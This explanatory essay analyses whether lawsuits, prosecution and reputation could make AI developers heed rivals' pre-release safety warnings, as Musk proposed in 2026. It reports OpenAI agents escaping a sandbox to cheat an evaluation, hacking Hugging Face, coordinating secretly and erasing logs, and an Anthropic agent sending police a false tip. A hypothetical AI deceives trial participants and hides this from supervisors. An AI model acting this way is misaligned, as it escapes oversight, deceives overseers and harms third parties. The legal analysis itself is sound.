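# Can Lawsuits and Reputation Enforce AI Safety Warnings Between Rival Developers?

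## What is proposed and how it is supposed to bind developers

A handful of companies train and release the most capable AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX. Each runs its own safety tests before releasing a model and decides for itself whether the results are good enough. In 2026 Musk proposed that developers also test one another's models before release, a practice known as cross-testing. A developer that found a danger in a rival's model would tell the public if the rival did not fix it.

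No US statute requires a developer to heed such a warning from a rival. Any pressure to do so has to come from people who sue after an injury, from prosecutors, or from customers and investors who take their money elsewhere. The hope is that this pressure would make ignoring a warning too expensive. Whether it would depends partly on courts and markets, and partly on whether rivals look for the danger and speak up about it.

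### Musk's proposal

Musk first set out the idea in an interview with *The Economist* on 20 July 2026, published on 23 July. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, he wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. He also wanted competitors to have a week or two with each new model before its release. That way, he said, "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company had a known security problem and was not working on it. Musk doubted that officials who do not build advanced models could judge whether one was fit for release. He wanted the scheme to start "immediately".

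Musk gave more detail about the proposal on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. According to the news site Infobae, developers would give rivals access to an upcoming model through an API, a software connection that lets other programs send the model requests and receive its answers. Each rival would run its own tests to check whether the model helped with biological or nuclear weapons, acted deceptively or behaved maliciously in other ways. If the developer did not fix a flaw, the rivals could warn the public. Musk wanted Google, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies to take part, but La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reported that he conceded nobody could impose this on China.

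Musk's main reason was that people are poor judges of their own work. In 李's abridged Chinese transcript of the All-In session, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he compares a developer that tests its own model to a pupil who marks his own homework. He also worried that developers tune their models to pass familiar tests without making them safer, and he thought different teams with different tests would catch more problems. He answered the objection that rivals would use their access to steal by saying that any attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers would be visible in the logs. He cited the American film industry's rating system as a precedent, and he allowed that more regulation might follow in time, perhaps from a body that Congress would set up.

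Legal liability is the part of the plan that matters most for enforcement, but it is also the least documented. Infobae reports, in a Spanish paraphrase, that Musk thought possible civil or criminal claims would make it riskier to ignore competitors' warnings. 李's transcript has no such passage, though it leaves out parts of the session. Infobae does not report who Musk thought would sue, for what injury, or under which law, so it is safest to credit him with only the general idea.

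Accounts also differ on who would receive the warning. In Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*, a report on the July interview, rivals would flag risks to the US and Chinese governments. In Infobae's report on the September session, they would alert the public. The difference matters because customers and investors cannot react to a warning that only governments see.

### Five links

A rival's test changes what a developer does only if five steps happen in order. The rival gets access to the model, finds a problem, and publicly warns about it. The developer then expects ignoring the warning to be costly, and changes its release decision. If any step fails, the developer releases the model as planned.

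Access means that the developer gives testers something close to the finished model, early enough to fix problems and with few enough restrictions for the tests to be informative. In July 2026 no developer did this routinely. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the members do not share unreleased models with one another and that xAI is not a member. A tester with only API access can also see how the model responds to requests, but not the developer's internal logs or how its staff use the model.

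A finding has to be real, and other people have to be able to check it. Musk's case is strongest here, since five teams with separate methods would very likely find more than a single team would. But finding no problems in a week or two is fairly weak evidence about behaviour that appears only in long or unusual tasks.

A competitor then has to publish. It may gain from exaggerating a danger, but it may also prefer to keep quiet because its rival will soon have access to its next model.

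The expected cost is where lawsuits and reputation come in, and a little algebra helps. Suppose that releasing now, instead of after a repair, is worth *B* to the developer. Let *p* be the chance that the release leads to a harm for which the developer has to pay, and *L* the amount it would then pay. Without a warning, the legal cost to be expected is *pL*. A public warning might raise the chance of having to pay to *p′*, because injured people can prove more, and the amount to *L′*, because courts treat a developer that knew of the danger more harshly. It might also bring a loss of business and investment, *R*, whether or not any harm follows. The warning changes the release decision only if

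*pL* < *B* < *p′L′* + *R*.

A developer would wait without a warning if *pL* already exceeds *B*, and will release despite one if *B* exceeds everything on the right-hand side. A warning can greatly increase the expected legal cost without changing the developer's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early release is worth $300 million and the developer has a 1% chance of having to pay $5 billion. The expected legal cost is $50 million, so the developer releases. If a rival's warning doubles the chance to 2% and raises the payment to $8 billion, the expected legal cost rises to $160 million. The developer still releases unless it also expects to lose at least $140 million in reputation.

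This calculation assumes a developer that weighs only expected gains and losses, which overstates the scheme's effect in some ways and understates it in others (executives may fear a lawsuit more than the expected penalty justifies, or may want to do the right thing). But the size of *B* is a problem, for a reason Musk himself gave. Infobae reports that he said at the All-In Summit that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are so close in ability that either company would give the other an advantage by pausing. The closer the race, the more a few weeks are worth, and the larger the expected penalty has to be.

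### Statute, judge-made liability and reputation

Legislatures pass statutes, which can require something in advance, such as a test or a licence, and officials can enforce them before anybody gets hurt. Judge-made liability, the larger part of tort law, usually applies after someone has been injured. The injured person sues and has to show that the defendant's conduct or product caused the injury. The court's ruling then guides later cases, and the prospect of such rulings is supposed to make companies careful beforehand.

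The legal claims that matter most for AI developers are negligence and product liability. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would. Product liability makes a seller legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product or by inadequate warnings about it. A rival's public warning would be most obviously useful in a negligence case, as evidence of what lawyers call notice, meaning that the developer had heard of the danger before the harm occurred.

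Another option is strict liability, which Kahn (2026) defines in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* as responsibility for harm regardless of negligence or intent. His example is a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable for any injury the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took. Under such a rule, an injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless, so the lawsuit would depend less on a rival's warning.

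Criminal law fits neither description neatly. Statutes define most crimes, but none makes it a crime to release a model over a competitor's objection, so a prosecutor would have to charge the developer with an existing general offence.

Reputation can penalize a developer without a court, because customers can leave on the day of a warning, before any harm and without proof. They can also leave over a warning that turns out to be wrong. Economists who study this measure reputational loss as the fall in a company's value beyond the fines, damages and repair costs that the news implies, so that they do not count the lawsuit twice. But only people who do business with a company can penalize it this way. A stranger whose hospital loses power because of someone else's AI agent is not a customer and has to rely on the courts.

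### The Hugging Face incident

On 11 July 2026, a few days before *The Economist* spoke to Musk, an OpenAI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agent, a model set up to carry out computer tasks by itself, had left its test environment for the open internet. The incident made the issue urgent, though OpenAI had not yet disclosed its part in it when Musk gave the interview. La Nouvelle Tribune, drawing on OpenAI's explanations, reports that the agent ran on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and used stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw. In OpenAI's first account, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported it, two models had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to cheat on an internal evaluation.

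METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk, published a fuller investigation on 26 August 2026. About 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board among themselves, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The agents took four hours to devise a way around a security test named ExploitGym. Some later tried to erase the traces from their own activity logs. METR's report differs somewhat from the first account on the motive. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

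OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish its agents' probable role until 20 July. La Nouvelle Tribune adds that OpenAI had detected signs of abnormal agent activity as early as May. Musk's account at the All-In Summit was less precise. According to 李's transcript, he said the agents had worked on Hugging Face for a whole week and had administrator rights on OpenAI's servers, though a week fits OpenAI's delay better than the length of the attack.

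The incident supports Musk's argument against developers marking their own homework, since OpenAI missed what its own agents were doing. It fits his remedy less well, because the damage came from an internal evaluation, without any decision to release a product. A rival with two weeks of API access might have noticed that the model tended to escape its restraints, but might just as easily have seen nothing, because the failure involved hundreds of agents inside OpenAI's own test set-up.

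### Who should do the checking

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers give independent evaluators who work for no competitor "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow. These evaluators could in principle watch internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began, and they would have no product to sell.

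Amodei's evaluators, however, would have access only at the developer's invitation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Huamani and Chan that until companies make their commitments firm and public, such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Other critics doubted how independent the evaluators could be, and asked who would write their standards. The rival developers in Musk's plan would see less than Amodei's evaluators, but they would have less reason to soften their criticism because their income does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

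Amodei also wants measures that evaluators cannot provide. His essay calls for regulation, common safety standards among the leading companies, and agreement between governments on limits. The mildest limit would be a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the hardest to get would be a general slowdown. Musk had posted that "Dario is right", which many people took as support for these proposals, but he explained at the All-In Summit that he had meant Amodei's view of the danger.

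### Whether existing pressures are enough

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks that developers do not need a pact or pressure from rivals. In a post on X on 15 September, he wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it can train its models safely, and that AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also argued that a lab that neglects misalignment will fall behind, because people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). He cited Meta's own conduct as evidence, saying it had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. He did favour outside evaluators, which he called "industry best practice" (Mathur,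 *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took a similar position the same week. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he sees safety as a matter for engineers more than for lawyers and expects market pressure to hold companies accountable.

If Zuckerberg is right, the expected cost is already high enough and cross-testing adds little. But his commercial argument only covers agents that disobey their customers. Customers will surely avoid those, but they may not avoid an agent that obeys them and harms somebody else. The Muse delay is also a single example, reported by the company that gets the credit for it, and it cannot show whether fear of lawsuits influenced the decision.

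David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a sharper conclusion from the same premise, telling the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Josh Marshall, who quotes the remark in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026), is no ally of Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue. Sacks cites it as a reason to leave the companies alone, whereas Marshall objects to externalities, the costs that a business imposes on others and does not pay for. He thinks the technology industry has relied on them for a quarter of a century.

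The economist Dean Baker goes further than either. Writing in Common Dreams, he calls criminal liability the simplest route, and he wants executives to know that they could lose their money and go to prison. He does not expect the Trump administration's Justice Department to act in the public interest, so he looks to state prosecutors and private suits. His hypothetical cases are fairly ordinary, and they suit a court much better than human extinction does because victims would survive to sue. They include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes crashes, one that falsifies clinical trial data, and one that scrambles a bank's records.

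Baker compares reckless developers to drunk drivers, but the comparison supports a statute against reckless development, which is not the remedy he puts first. Drunk driving is a crime by statute, and a driver can go to jail for it without having hit anyone. A developer's critics have no such statute to use when they rely on general laws about harm. Baker says sensible regulation would be desirable, but he doesn't trust the people who would currently run it.

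### Those who want legislation

Some members of Congress want new rules. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, called for more regulation after the Hugging Face attack. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, but that OpenAI need not wait for one before acting. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's idea that the government should exempt the leading labs from antitrust law so that they can coordinate. He did not want a small group of companies with a common commercial interest to write the rules. This would also be a reasonable objection to cross-testing if the largest developers chose the tests.

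Strict liability was also gaining support by October, according to Kahn, although he warned that it might not work and could curtail open-source development. A legislature could impose it directly, or courts could extend existing rules.

Kahn also describes the nearest thing to a federal command so far. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company had apparently discovered this only by searching old logs, and it told the governments concerned months after the events. The White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose any such incident at once and to help repair the damage. Such an order could produce information that a plaintiff or journalist might use, but it does not require a developer to delay a model because a competitor thinks it unsafe.

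Press coverage from July to mid-October 2026 names no rival that accepted Musk's plan. Altman pledged to match Amodei's embedded evaluators, which is different from opening an unreleased model to xAI. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a joint standards body, while Zuckerberg preferred that each company look after itself. Musk had told *The Economist* that he would set personal differences aside and talk to Altman if he had to. The two were then in court over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a business.

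## Legal theory: how a rival's warning could make a developer liable

Suppose a rival tests a developer's new model and announces that the model can help an attacker break into hospital computer systems. The developer releases the model unchanged. Three months later, a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's network for nine days. The attack ruins some equipment, the hospital cancels operations and loses income, and a patient dies because an alarm never reaches the nurses. The hospital and the patient's family sue the developer.

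The plaintiffs' main claim would be negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The plaintiffs have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injuries, and that courts award compensation for injuries of that type.

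### Duty

The hospital can sue even though it never bought anything from the developer. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, at least for physical injury and property damage. Software has no special immunity. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that Section 230, the best-known protection for internet companies, covers material that other people post on a website, not software in general.

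The developer's best reply is that a criminal attacked the hospital. Judges sometimes rule that a seller has no duty to guard against misuse of an ordinary product. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who don't have to check that their customers have valid licences, even though some will drive badly. A court could treat a general-purpose model the same way. Otherwise, a developer whose model taught programming well would be liable for every student who used those skills to steal.

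The rival's warning weakens this comparison. A car dealer knows only that some drivers are reckless, whereas the developer had heard that this model could do serious damage to a particular kind of victim. So the attack was foreseeable in some detail, and a judge would find it harder to dismiss the case before trial. Ramakrishnan thinks exempting developers from all liability for misuse is indefensible, but he leaves open how far that liability should go.

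### Breach and the Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. Care is due when

*B* < *PL*.

Suppose the danger is a wave of attacks on hospitals across the country that would do $10 billion of harm, and the developer could prevent it by delaying the release for repairs at a cost of $200 million. If the probability of the attacks is 1%, the expected harm is $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it is reasonable to release the model. The expected harm equals the cost of the delay when the probability is 2%. If a credible warning raises the estimated probability to 5%, the expected harm is $500 million and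 the release is negligent.

The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but a careful developer would have assigned a different probability to an attack, given what it knew on the day of release. A vague or poorly supported warning would barely change that probability, as would another warning from a rival that objects to every release.

A delay rarely removes a danger completely, and the formula counts only the part it removes. If repairs would have cut the chance of the attacks from 5% to 3.5%, they would have prevented $150 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million, and releasing without them would again be reasonable. The burden should also include what other people lose by waiting, such as hospital security staff who would have used the model to find their own weak points. Jurors rarely see this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes,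 they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and after hearing from the dead patient's family they may be unwilling to weigh the cost of repairs against the probability of harm.

The formula also doesn't predict what the developer will do, because Hand's *L* is the whole harm, not just the part the developer expects to pay for. If the developer believes that victims would win their cases three times in ten, its expected liability from a 5% chance of a $10 billion harm is $150 million. Waiting would cost $200 million, so it would release the model even though a court would call the release negligent.

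### Following the industry's custom

The developer might argue that its competitors release models after the same amount of testing. Hand rejected this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed weather reports that had sent other tugs into shelter. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. An industry's custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not a complete defence.

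The case fits a rival's warning fairly well, because the tug owners were at fault for their crews' inability to hear a warning that others had heard. But many AI developers' safety measures are harder to check than a tug's radio, which anyone could see. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that many developers disclose so little about their tests and safety measures that outsiders struggle to verify their claims or establish who is liable after an accident.

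If cross-testing became common, custom could start to help plaintiffs, because a developer that refused to take part would have to explain why. Legislators could strengthen this effect. Ramakrishnan raises the option of imposing extra damages, or personal liability for directors, when a developer causes a catastrophe after failing to use a safety precaution that a comparable developer already used.

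The developer may instead say that nobody knows how to remove the dangerous ability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees this as a serious gap in negligence law. In a manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, he argues that a court cannot fault a developer unless it can name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument seems stronger, though a court may hesitate to apply the rule to a model that nearly everyone uses harmlessly.

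### What the warning can prove

The hospital can prove notice by producing the rival's announcement and, ideally, an email in which the developer's staff discuss it. Without that warning, the hospital would have to show that a careful developer would have found the danger on its own.

But the judge may forbid the jury to treat the announcement as proof that the model was dangerous. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement made outside court is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true, and courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The announcement is not hearsay when the hospital offers it only to show that the developer had heard the allegation, because that doesn't depend on whether the rival was right. If the hospital offers it to show that the model could break into hospital networks, it is hearsay, and the jury would be relying on a rival that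 has a commercial interest and has not testified under oath or been cross-examined. The judge can admit the announcement as evidence of notice and tell the jurors to use it for nothing else.

The hospital therefore needs expert witnesses to establish what the model can do. The rival's testers could describe their work in court, or an independent specialist could repeat it. Under Rule 702, the judge first decides whether the testimony is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, so a warning with full records and a repeatable test helps a plaintiff much more than a bare statement that a model is unsafe.

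The experts may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organisations and make up most of their staff. Some probably still hold shares in their old employers, and their organisations need the developers' permission to examine new models. With cross-testing, more competent outsiders would have examined a model before the accident, though the developer's lawyers would surely question their impartiality by asking who paid them.

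Negligence law requires a reasonable response to a warning, and sometimes the reasonable response is to reject it. The developer can therefore defend itself by showing that it took the warning seriously. If its engineers repeated the rival's test, found a mistake in it and recorded their reasons for going ahead, the jury may well conclude that they were careful.

A public warning also reaches the hospital. If its managers read that attackers could exploit a weakness and left it open for three months, the developer would ask the jury to assign the hospital part of the blame. If the jury did, most states would reduce the hospital's damages.

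### Criminals, causation and financial loss

The criminal's role also matters to causation, because courts sometimes hold that a later crime breaks the legal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. The second *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, which influences judges, limits this defence. If a defendant's conduct was negligent because someone was likely to act in a certain way, that person's act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. The rival had warned of exactly this crime, so the hospital is in a fairly strong position.

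The hospital's case is weaker on whether the attack would have happened anyway. The hospital has to prove that delaying and repairing the model would have stopped this attacker. The developer can answer that the attacker would have found a way around the repaired model's restrictions. This has some support, since the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, according to a report that Ramakrishnan cites. The developer can also answer that the attacker would have used another company's model. This becomes more plausible the closer the leading models are in ability, so close competition weakens the lawsuit as well as making delay more expensive.

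How a developer releases its model also affects what the hospital can prove. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the logs may record what the attacker asked and what he received. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the hospital may never learn which model he used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can find that publishing the model was itself careless.

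Weil expects many claims against AI developers to fail because plaintiffs must link the careless act to the injury. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, because courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning.

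The patient's family can easily show damage, since negligence law compensates for death and physical injury. The hospital can claim for its ruined equipment and probably for the resulting lost income. But a laboratory across town that lost a week of orders would probably recover nothing, because courts allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. This rule could also apply to the hospital if the attacker had only locked its files and demanded money. The gap is large, since many cyberattacks and frauds cost a great deal without injuring anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill it by requiring developers to take care that their agents do not commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them.

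If the developer's own agent had instead attacked the hospital without instructions, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no outside criminal would share the blame. California's AB 316 also prevents a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, though it still allows arguments about causation and foreseeability. Ramakrishnan proposes that juries in such cases be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. If courts adopted his rule, the hospital could get its case to a jury without a rival's warning, although the warning would still help it win.

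### Product liability

The hospital could add a product liability claim, which would shift attention from the company to its product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends this approach partly because outsiders can examine a product more easily than a developer's practices, which are often opaque. A rival's test also examines the product, so the rival and the hospital's lawyers would be investigating much the same thing.

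Lawyers distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. As The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. This category does not fit a model that would help any attacker who asked in the same way. The hospital would have to argue that the design was defective, which in many states requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. If a rival's model is about as capable but reliably refuses to help with attacks on hospitals, the plaintiffs can present it as the safer design. Some courts ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is an awkward test when the victim was not a consumer.

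A failure-to-warn claim fits the hospital's case poorly, because the attacker knew what he was doing and a notice in the instructions would not have discouraged him. The claim would be stronger if the model had injured its own user, for example by giving dangerous medical advice, and the developer had known of the problem and kept quiet. Even then, the developer might argue that the rival had already made the problem public.

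It is also unclear whether a model is legally a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence. Even if every court agreed that a model on sale is a product, product liability would not cover harm from models that a company uses internally, that thieves steal, or that it gives away. Negligence law would therefore still govern an escape like the one at OpenAI.

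### Punitive damages

Plaintiffs who win receive compensation and may also receive punitive damages. Punitive damages require more than carelessness, usually malice or reckless indifference to other people's rights. Courts often describe recklessness as consciously disregarding a known and substantial danger. Many states require clear and convincing evidence of malice or recklessness, a higher standard of proof than in ordinary civil claims.

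An ignored warning is good evidence of this state of mind. If an executive accepted in an internal message that the rival was right but ordered the release anyway because a competitor was about to launch, that message would support punitive damages much better than one in which engineers explained why they thought the rival's test was flawed. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer would invite a punitive award if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk.

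A developer has a reason to avoid learning of dangers, because knowing about them increases the penalty. Its safety tests may help show that it was careful, but they also create documents that plaintiffs can use to prove it knew of a danger. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst side effects of liability for AI, since society relies on developers to discover what their models can do. A rival's public warning avoids this problem, because the developer cannot choose to remain ignorant of it. But the developer can refuse to give the rival access, and its lawyers may well advise it to. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could counter this by making developers pay additional damages if they injure someone without having used independent evaluators.

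### Harm larger than the company can pay

Everything so far assumes that the developer can pay the judgment. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and other people bear the remaining 95% of the expected harm. A $200 million repair that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than the expected loss it avoided.

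A warning can still change the company's decision at this scale. If it raises the estimated probability to 1%, the company's expected loss becomes $500 million, and the $200 million repair is worth making. But the company still has no financial reason to make a $2 billion repair, even though the expected harm to everyone has risen to $10 billion. If the rival warns that the possible harm is $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the company's calculation does not change, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

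Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence handles this better than strict liability (liability regardless of fault), because a careful company can escape liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that might do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the company at $60 million ($10 million plus 1% of $5 billion). Under negligence, the company would prefer the advanced programme if it expected a court to accept it as reasonable care, since it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages.

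But on the same figures, the company would not choose the comprehensive programme, even if courts required it. That programme costs $200 million, while the company could run the basic one, accept losing any lawsuit, and still expect to pay only $60 million. Yet moving from the basic to the comprehensive programme would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million. So negligence law narrows the gap but does not close it, at least for a company that cares only about money.

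Large claims can even encourage recklessness. A company that expects a trial to bankrupt it has little more to lose, so it may take bigger risks beforehand in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in financial trouble might race even faster towards more powerful AI.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out the standard account of when liability works worse than regulation. Liability works well when companies know more than officials about the dangers of what they do and the cost of reducing them. It also saves administrative expense, because courts act only after something goes wrong. It works badly when companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years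 to appear or is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation.

AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which counts in favour of liability. A rival's warning informs the public and makes it harder for the developer to escape a suit, but it doesn't increase the developer's ability to pay damages. On Shavell's reasoning, the threat of lawsuits might therefore work tolerably well for attacks on hospitals that cost $10 billion, but poorly for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. In 2024, when he thought that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, Ramakrishnan wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". By 2026 he thought there was an urgent need to regulate models before their release.

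### Weil's proposal and the objections to it

Weil agrees in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that existing law fails here. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

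Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives an example in which an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe, $2 billion, is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

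This would greatly increase how much a developer could lose in an ordinary lawsuit, but courts could not easily award it under present law, which requires proof of malice or recklessness. Weil concedes that plaintiffs will usually be unable to prove either, and he wants courts or legislators to drop the requirement for such cases. In some cases, evidence that a developer ignored a rival's warning might provide that proof.

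The size of the award is a harder problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would receive $90 million in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion he wants the developer to pay. The Court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's award is based mostly on a danger to strangers who were never injured. He points out that some precedents allow high multiples, but a state legislature could not override the constitutional limits.

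The jury would also need to know where the 0.2% comes from. The right award would be $200 million if the true figure were 0.02%, and $20 billion if it were 2%. Weil argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair point about regulators, but the jury's estimate would still be a guess.

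The proposal also depends on near misses. Weil accepts that if small failures rarely come before large ones, courts will have few cases in which to award the damages. He also accepts an objection, raised in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. He responds that the damages should increase most where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A rival's warning cannot replace a near miss, because nobody can sue for negligence until someone has suffered harm.

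Weil would combine these damages with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* he compares advanced AI development to blasting with dynamite, where that rule already applies. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would extend it to AI. They have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things such as guns, and under the third *Restatement* it does not cover activities in common use. He also thinks strict liability would make models less useful. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would train its model to refuse questions about them, including the many from people with good reasons to ask. Weil would rather subsidize useful AI than let developers leave other people to bear the risks. Ramakrishnan replies that only a very precisely targeted subsidy would change what a model refuses to answer, and that legislators are unlikely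 to enact one.

Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models become more dangerous. A developer that could not find an insurer, or persuade investors to put up the money instead, could not release its model. A rival's warning would then have some effect before anyone got hurt, because an insurer would presumably read it before setting a price. Weil rejects the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear power operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, because he wants developers to bear the risk of the very worst outcomes.

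Weil is one of the strongest advocates of liability for AI, but he does not think judges alone can establish it in time. Developers will not change their behavior until they expect to pay damages, and he wants legislation to create that expectation. His view does not fit well with the hope that a rival's warning could restrain a developer without a new statute.

### Prosecutors and shareholders

A prosecutor could also use the warning. The Model Penal Code, the basis of many states' criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. In many states, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter. A warning that an executive read and believed would be strong evidence that she knew of the risk, but an executive who sincerely thought the rival was wrong would not have consciously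 disregarded it. The prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the release caused the death, even though a criminal carried out the attack. The federal computer-crime statute is less promising because it requires intentional or knowing access to someone else's computer. Les Leopold, who wants executives prosecuted when their systems hack others, concedes in Common Dreams that a company might escape by saying it had no idea what its program would do. A public warning would weaken that defense, but knowing that a model might break into a computer is still different from intending it to.

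Investors can sue a developer under federal securities law over what it says about safety. They have to show that it knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money as a result. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as that a company takes safety seriously. A rival's warning may lead the developer to say something more specific. If it replies that its tests found no ability to attack hospitals in its model, when they had found one, investors have a much better case. But investors also learn about the danger from the warning, so those who bought shares afterwards will find it harder to claim that the company deceived them.

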